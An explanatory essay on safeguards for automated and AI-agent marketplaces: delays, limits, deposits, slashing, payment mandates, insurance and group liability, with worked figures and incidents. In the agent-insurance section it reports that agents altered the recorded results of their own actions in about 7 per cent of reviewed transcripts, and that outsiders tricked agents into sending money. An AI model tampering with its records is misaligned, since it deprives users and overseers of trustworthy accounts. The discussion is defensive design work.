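A program can reply immediately and still leave time to correct a mistake if its reply is reversible. In the marketplace with 1,000 false alarms a day, suppose the program freezes an account for an hour instead of destroying 100 units of its owner's property. If an innocent agent loses 0.1 units from each freeze, the false alarms cause a total loss of 100 units a day, as much as a single theft. A person or a slower program can then check the evidence before anything permanent happens. But some freezes do lasting damage, for example when an agent misses a payment and loses a contract, so the marketplace would have to compensate agents whose accounts it freezes by mistake.

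The reply also has to be proportionate, or two programs can turn a small error into a large loss. Suppose a monitor reports a loss of 100 that never happened, and each program responds to each loss by inflicting another half as large. The replies shrink and add up to about 100. If each reply is instead 20 per cent larger than the loss it answers, the tenth causes a loss of 619. At ten replies a second, the programs reach that point in one second.

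This restraint weakens deterrence. When thieves often escape, the penalty has to be much larger than the theft to deter them, and a proportionate reply is not that large. An automatic reply can therefore be safe and still deter theft only if it almost always catches the thief.

Automatic retaliation can work for some offences if the evidence is hard to forge. Ethereum takes part of a validator's deposit if the validator signs two conflicting blocks. Both signatures require the validator's private key, and any computer on the network can check them, so nobody has to guess what happened or whose key was used. A rival without the key can't frame the validator, though an honest operator who runs the same key on two machines by mistake can still lose money.

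Most thefts leave no such proof. A thief with a stolen password sends the same valid instructions as the owner, and a program that sees only those instructions can't tell the thief from the owner. An unusual transfer might justify a short freeze, which hardly punishes anyone but may keep the money from leaving.

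## What can protect property when retaliation cannot?

An owner can slow down transfers so that there is time to interrupt a theft. A marketplace where thieves can't be traced can require a deposit from every agent before giving it access to valuable property. Neither measure depends on identifying the thief afterwards, but honest users also have to wait for transfers and put down deposits.

### Delays, limits and halts

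Delayed settlement makes a transfer final only after a waiting period, during which the owner or a monitor can cancel it. If an owner notices half of all thefts within an hour and 95 per cent within a day, a one-hour delay cuts a raider's expected gain from 100 to 50, and a one-day delay cuts it to 5.

A delay of this kind protected the Rainbow Bridge, which moves assets between the Ethereum and NEAR blockchains. Anyone who posts a deposit can report new NEAR blocks to the bridge, and independent programs called watchdogs can challenge a false report before the bridge relies on it. On 20 August 2022 an attacker submitted a forged block. According to Alex Shevchenko's *on the Rainbow Bridge attack during the weekend* (2022), such false information could have lost the bridge all its funds, and the attacker chose early Saturday morning hoping the security team would be unavailable. ForkLog's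 *Hacker's failed Rainbow Bridge cross-chain attack costs him 5 ETH* (2022) reports that the automatic defence stopped the attack within 31 seconds. No user lost money, and the attacker forfeited 5 ether, worth about $7,850, even though nobody had identified them.

The watchdogs could act so quickly because they could compare the forged block with the real blockchain. A transfer made with a stolen password can't be checked this way, so a delay helps only if the owner or a monitor notices something odd in time.

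Delaying a $10,000 payment by one day costs only $1.37 in interest at 5 per cent a year. But an agent that buys data every few seconds can't wait a day for each payment to clear. A marketplace could delay only large transfers, though a thief would then split the money into small ones.

A withdrawal limit works even if a thief splits the theft into many small transfers, because it caps the total that can leave an account in a given time. If an account holds 10,000 and can send 500 in any 24 hours, a thief needs 20 days to empty it, and an owner who checks it every 24 hours loses at most 500. The owner must also spread a payment of 2,000 over several days or raise the limit, and a thief will try to raise it too.

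Withdrawal limits failed at the trading platform Drift in spring 2026 because attackers with administrative privileges could remove them. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* describes how the attackers listed a worthless token as collateral at an inflated price, removed the limits and made 31 rapid withdrawals. The value held on the platform fell from about $550 million to under $300 million. If changes to the limits had taken a day to come into force, Drift would have had that time to notice them.

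Escrow also delays payment until the seller has delivered. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, an Ethereum standard proposed in February 2026. Under this standard, a customer pays into escrow, an agent submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether to release the money or refund it. This protects the customer from an agent that takes the money and does nothing, but both sides have to trust the evaluator.

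A halt stops everyone at once, as the five-second pause did in the Flash Crash. A marketplace could halt automatically whenever withdrawals rise to several times their normal level, without identifying who is making them. If honest agents normally move $1 million a minute, a ten-minute false alarm would delay $10 million in transfers. An attacker could also trigger halts to keep rivals from trading.

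### Auctions that make small speed advantages worthless

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a way to end the races over outdated prices on stock exchanges. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at a single price. Within the interval, it would not matter whose order arrived first.

Suppose a fast trader can react to news 0.1 milliseconds sooner than the market maker whose price is out of date. In continuous trading, the trader can always buy at the old price before the market maker cancels. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, the head start matters only if the news comes so close to the auction that the trader's order arrives in time and the market maker's cancellation doesn't, which happens about once in 1,000 times. Even then, several fast traders would probably want the same shares, and their bids would push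 the price up towards its new value.

In 2013 Budish and colleagues also told the CFTC that batching orders into auctions should make small flash crashes less likely, because it would deepen the market. Honest traders would wait a twentieth of a second on average. The auctions would not stop a thief with a stolen password, because that kind of theft doesn't depend on being faster than other traders.

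A smart contract can use the same idea against flash loans, which must be repaid within a single transaction. If it makes users wait until the next block before withdrawing what they put in, nobody can exploit it with a flash loan, though a thief with enough money of its own still could.

### Deposits from agents that nobody can name

A deposit lets a marketplace punish an agent without knowing who runs it. The agent posts money before it can reach anyone's property and forfeits it if someone proves a theft. The evidence has to lead to the deposit but not to its owner. If q is the chance that this happens and the thief has nothing else to lose, a deposit D deters a theft worth G when

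D ≥ G / q

If a theft is worth 1,000 and the chance of detecting it is 0.8, the deposit must be at least 1,250. A disposable name doesn't help the thief, because each new name needs a new deposit. The deposit must also stay locked until victims have had time to notice a theft. The intrusion at Medicare came to light after 84 days, so to cover one like it, the deposit would have to stay locked for 84 days after the agent's last action.

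Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built a deposit system for AI agents.

1. The company that provides an agent registers a promise, such as that the agent will pay only approved merchants, and puts money into a smart contract.
2. Software records each action and sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record, which exposes any later change.
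3. A user who suspects a breach files a claim and posts a small bond.
4. An independent verifier checks the record. The contract then either pays the user or gives the bond to the company. If the company doesn't produce the record within three days, the user wins.

The record needs this protection because agents may tamper with it. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack found that agents had altered the results of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it reviewed.

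Across three sets of tests, the system detected a breach in 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained one. The share rose to 79.8 per cent when agents kept better records of things like what the user had authorised. The system also wrongly reported breaches in 7.4 per cent of the runs that had none. It did best on the tests closest to theft, in which outsiders tried to trick agents into acts such as sending them money. It detected 93 per cent of the successful attacks in those tests.

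Wrongful forfeiture raises the required deposit, just as mistaken retaliation raises the loss needed to deter a raid. If an honest agent forfeits its deposit with probability b, the condition becomes D ≥ G/(q − b). At the overall rates of q = 79.8 per cent and b = 7.4 per cent, deterring a theft worth 1,000 requires a deposit of about 1,381. If users filed every claim that would succeed, an honest agent would lose an average of about 102 per run, which is far too much for most jobs.

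The size of the total reserve also matters. In one example from Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, a company deposits 1 ether and promises 0.1 ether per breach, which covers ten claims. A company whose agent robbed 100 customers at once would lose only 1 ether. It could also provoke breaches in its own sessions and pay the reserve to itself before the victims claimed. Customers could see that the reserve was empty, so the company could do this only once under the same name.

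A deposit also can't deter a hacker who breaks in without posting one. The Rainbow Bridge attacker lost 5 ether because the bridge required a deposit from anyone who submitted a block.

### How Ethereum takes validators' deposits

Ethereum has for years automatically confiscated deposits from validators that break certain rules. *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties* lists three offences: proposing two blocks for the same slot, voting for two candidates for the same block, and casting a vote that effectively rewrites the ledger's history.

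The network immediately destroys 0.0078125 ether of an offender's 32-ether deposit. It then takes 36 days to remove the validator, and the deposit shrinks a little during that time. On day 18 the network imposes a second penalty, for which *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* gives the formula

second penalty = 3 × offender's deposit × (deposits of all recent offenders / all deposits)

Each offender loses 0.96 ether of its 32 if recent offenders hold 1 per cent of all deposits, and all 32 if they hold a third. A lone offender loses practically nothing at this stage. eth2book.info's *Part 2* explains that this is because a single fault poses little threat, while a mass offence might be an attempt to make the network accept conflicting blocks.

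A marketplace could use a similar formula to punish coordinated raids more heavily than isolated ones. But agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake on the same day, so a faulty update could cost thousands of honest operators their whole deposits.

The network seldom uses these penalties. Rated's *Slashings*, a running count with entries into 2026, lists 573 penalised validators in 151 incidents, and puts the amount taken at 0.001 per cent of all the ether deposited. Penalties may be rare because deterrence works, or because most validators have nothing to gain from the offences. Some offenders may also escape. In *Contract Enforcement and Decentralized Consensus*, He and Li (2022) found that more than 75 per cent of punishable acts had gone unpunished, although they had not ruled out errors in their data source. If they were right, a deposit would have to be more than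 four times the gain to deter an offence.

Some of the penalties fell on operators who meant no harm. On 10 September 2025 the network penalised 39 validators belonging to the company Ankr. SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025) attributes this to a maintenance mistake that left a second copy of the validators running. Ankr shut down the affected machines within half an hour of the first detection, but the penalties were automatic.

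Ethereum's deposits are also far too small to deter a large theft. The validator in the trading-bot case lost about one ether, and only after it had collected the profit. The network has since cut the immediate penalty to less than a hundredth of that. Deterring a $25 million theft that was certain to be detected would have required a deposit of nearly 14,000 ether at the price of the time, instead of 32. At 5 per cent, tying up that much money would cost each honest validator $1.25 million a year. Flashbots' *Post mortem* (2023) reports a more practical remedy, fixing the software flaw that had made the theft possible.

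Smaller deposits can be enough when an agent has other things to lose. In one simulation by Gatta and colleagues, an agent could steal up to 70 per cent of the business that customers entrusted to it. A deposit of 30 per cent removed all temptation, because a thief would also have lost its reputation and future fees. But the deposit used up about 15 per cent of an honest agent's fees, and in their model, agents put less effort into their work as deposits rise. Gatta and colleagues recommend the smallest deposit that still prevents theft.

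*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* suggests that agents could post deposits of computing time or credits instead of money. Large deposits can shut out poorer users. The Bitcoin Street Journal reports that after the 2022 attack, Rainbow Bridge's developers considered raising the bridge's deposit but decided against it because that would have made the bridge "more permissioned".

### Making stolen access worth less

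An owner can also restrict what an agent can buy. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems for this. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user approves either a specific shopping cart or, for purchases made while the user is away, a mandate that limits what the agent may buy. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent works similarly but shows the shop and the payment network only the details each needs.

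If the mandate allows an agent to buy only printer paper from one shop for up to $50, a thief who hijacks the agent can get nothing else. But the limit also makes the agent pass up bargains at other shops. A thief who steals the owner's own key can sign a new mandate, so large payments may need a second approval. In the standard that Hua, Peng and colleagues propose, the customer's agent and either the customer or an insurer must approve the release of the customer's money.

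Keeping little money in each agent's wallet also limits losses, but it leaves money idle across many wallets. *AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) pools the money of many agents while limiting what a thief can take with one agent's key. In experiments, this reduced idle money by 52 to 77 per cent compared with separate wallets. However, the pool is a more valuable target than a single wallet.

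### Taking the money back

If someone can reverse a transfer, the victim can recover the money after it leaves, as long as they detect the theft before it moves out of reach. On 18 April 2026 thieves took tokens worth about $292 million from the cryptocurrency project Kelp DAO. Two days later the security council of Arbitrum, a blockchain connected to Ethereum, moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, out of the attacker's wallet without the attacker's key. Cryptopolitan reports that the council acted after law enforcement told it who the thief was, though in principle it needed to know only which wallet held the proceeds.

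The council recovered about a quarter of the stolen funds. The thieves had already deposited about $200 million of the stolen tokens at the lending platform Aave as collateral for a loan, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Hack Sparks $9 Billion Outflows From Top DeFi Lender* (2026). Taking those tokens back would have moved the loss from Kelp's users to Aave's. Aave's depositors already feared that the collateral might be worthless, and net withdrawals reached about $9 billion within days.

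Reversible payments are risky for honest sellers. A buyer could download a dataset, report a theft that never happened and get its money back, but the seller couldn't take back the data. Users also have to trust whoever can reverse transfers, because a council with that power could also take money from honest users.

### Insurance

Insurance pays the victim even if nobody finds the thief or the money. It doesn't reduce the thief's gain, and an insured owner may guard its property less carefully. An insurer can counter that carelessness by requiring better security or by demanding a deposit from the agent that handles the money.

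Hua, Peng and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs in which customers handed money to agents, which failed 15 per cent of the time on average. A customer could buy cover, and the insurer could require the agent to post collateral. When the premium equalled the expected loss, customers bought cover for 45 per cent of jobs and their average loss, not counting premiums, fell by 61 per cent. The insurer ended up 1,412 in debt. Such a premium breaks even on average, so the deficit was bad luck, but an insurer needs a margin to survive such losses. At twice that premium, the insurer stayed solvent, but customers covered only 13 per cent of jobs and their average loss fell by only 24 per cent.

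The simulated insurer could lose money even when demand for its cover was high. When it mistook every risky job for a safe one, its cover was effectively free. Customers took it for 82 per cent of jobs, and the insurer lost 67,483.

Failures in this simulation happened at random. Real thieves could look for insured accounts whose owners had become careless, or insure an account of their own and rob it. An insurer therefore needs good evidence that a theft took place, even though it doesn't need to know who did it.

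### Making a group pay

Sometimes investigators can trace a theft to a group but not to one member. Under group liability, every member pays. For example, ten agents with different operators might each post a deposit of 125, which all ten lose if any one of them steals. The group has 1,250 at stake, but a thief that takes 1,000 loses only its own 125. The rule deters the theft only if the other nine can stop or expose the thief.

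Members of the group have some reason to try to prevent theft. At a 0.8 chance of detection, a theft costs each of them 100 on average. If they put the risk of a theft at 10 per cent, each should be willing to spend up to 10 on monitoring that would prevent it, though each may hope that the others will do the monitoring. Filling the group with false names doesn't help a thief, because an operator that owns all ten agents loses the full 1,250.

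The blockchain Polkadot has applied a form of group liability to people who back its validators with their own money. Polkadot's *Offenses and slashes* states that when a validator commits an offence, the validator and its backers lose between 0.01 and 100 per cent of their deposits, depending on how serious the offence is. This gives backers a reason to choose validators carefully, but someone with a small deposit has little incentive to inspect a validator's work. Reforms planned for 2026 were due to change the rules for backers.

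When a group shares liability, honest members pay for offences they didn't commit, so they may refuse to admit newcomers. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing markets of AI agents, would have agents contribute to a common pool to share the risk of forfeiture. This makes a mistake less ruinous for an honest agent, but it also makes theft less risky for a dishonest one unless the other members keep watch.

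### Combining the protections

| Protection | Fast detection? | Known culprit? | Trusted third party? | Main cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement delay | Yes, before the delay ends | No | Sometimes, to settle disputes | Slower payments |
| Withdrawal limit | No, but losses grow with time | No | Not if software enforces it | Large payments take longer |
| Trading halt | Yes | No | Usually, the market's operator | Everyone has to stop |
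| Batch auction | No | No | Yes, the exchange | A very short wait |
| Deposit | Only before the deposit is released | No, only the right deposit | Yes, unless the evidence proves itself | Money tied up and wrongful forfeiture |
| Access controls | No | No | Often, to check permissions | Some legitimate purchases fail |
| Reversible transfer | Yes, before the money is out of reach | No, but someone must trace the money | Yes | Payments are less final |
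| Insurance | No | No | Yes, the insurer | Premiums |
| Group liability | Only before deposits are released | Only the group | Yes, unless the evidence proves itself | Paying for others' offences |

Some of these protections make others affordable. If an agent could empty an account holding 100,000, and victims detect 80 per cent of thefts, the agent would have to post a deposit of 125,000, more than the account is worth. If a withdrawal limit stops it from taking more than 1,000 before the owner notices, a deposit of 1,250 is enough. An insurer would then cover at most 1,000, and the owner could still approve larger payments personally.
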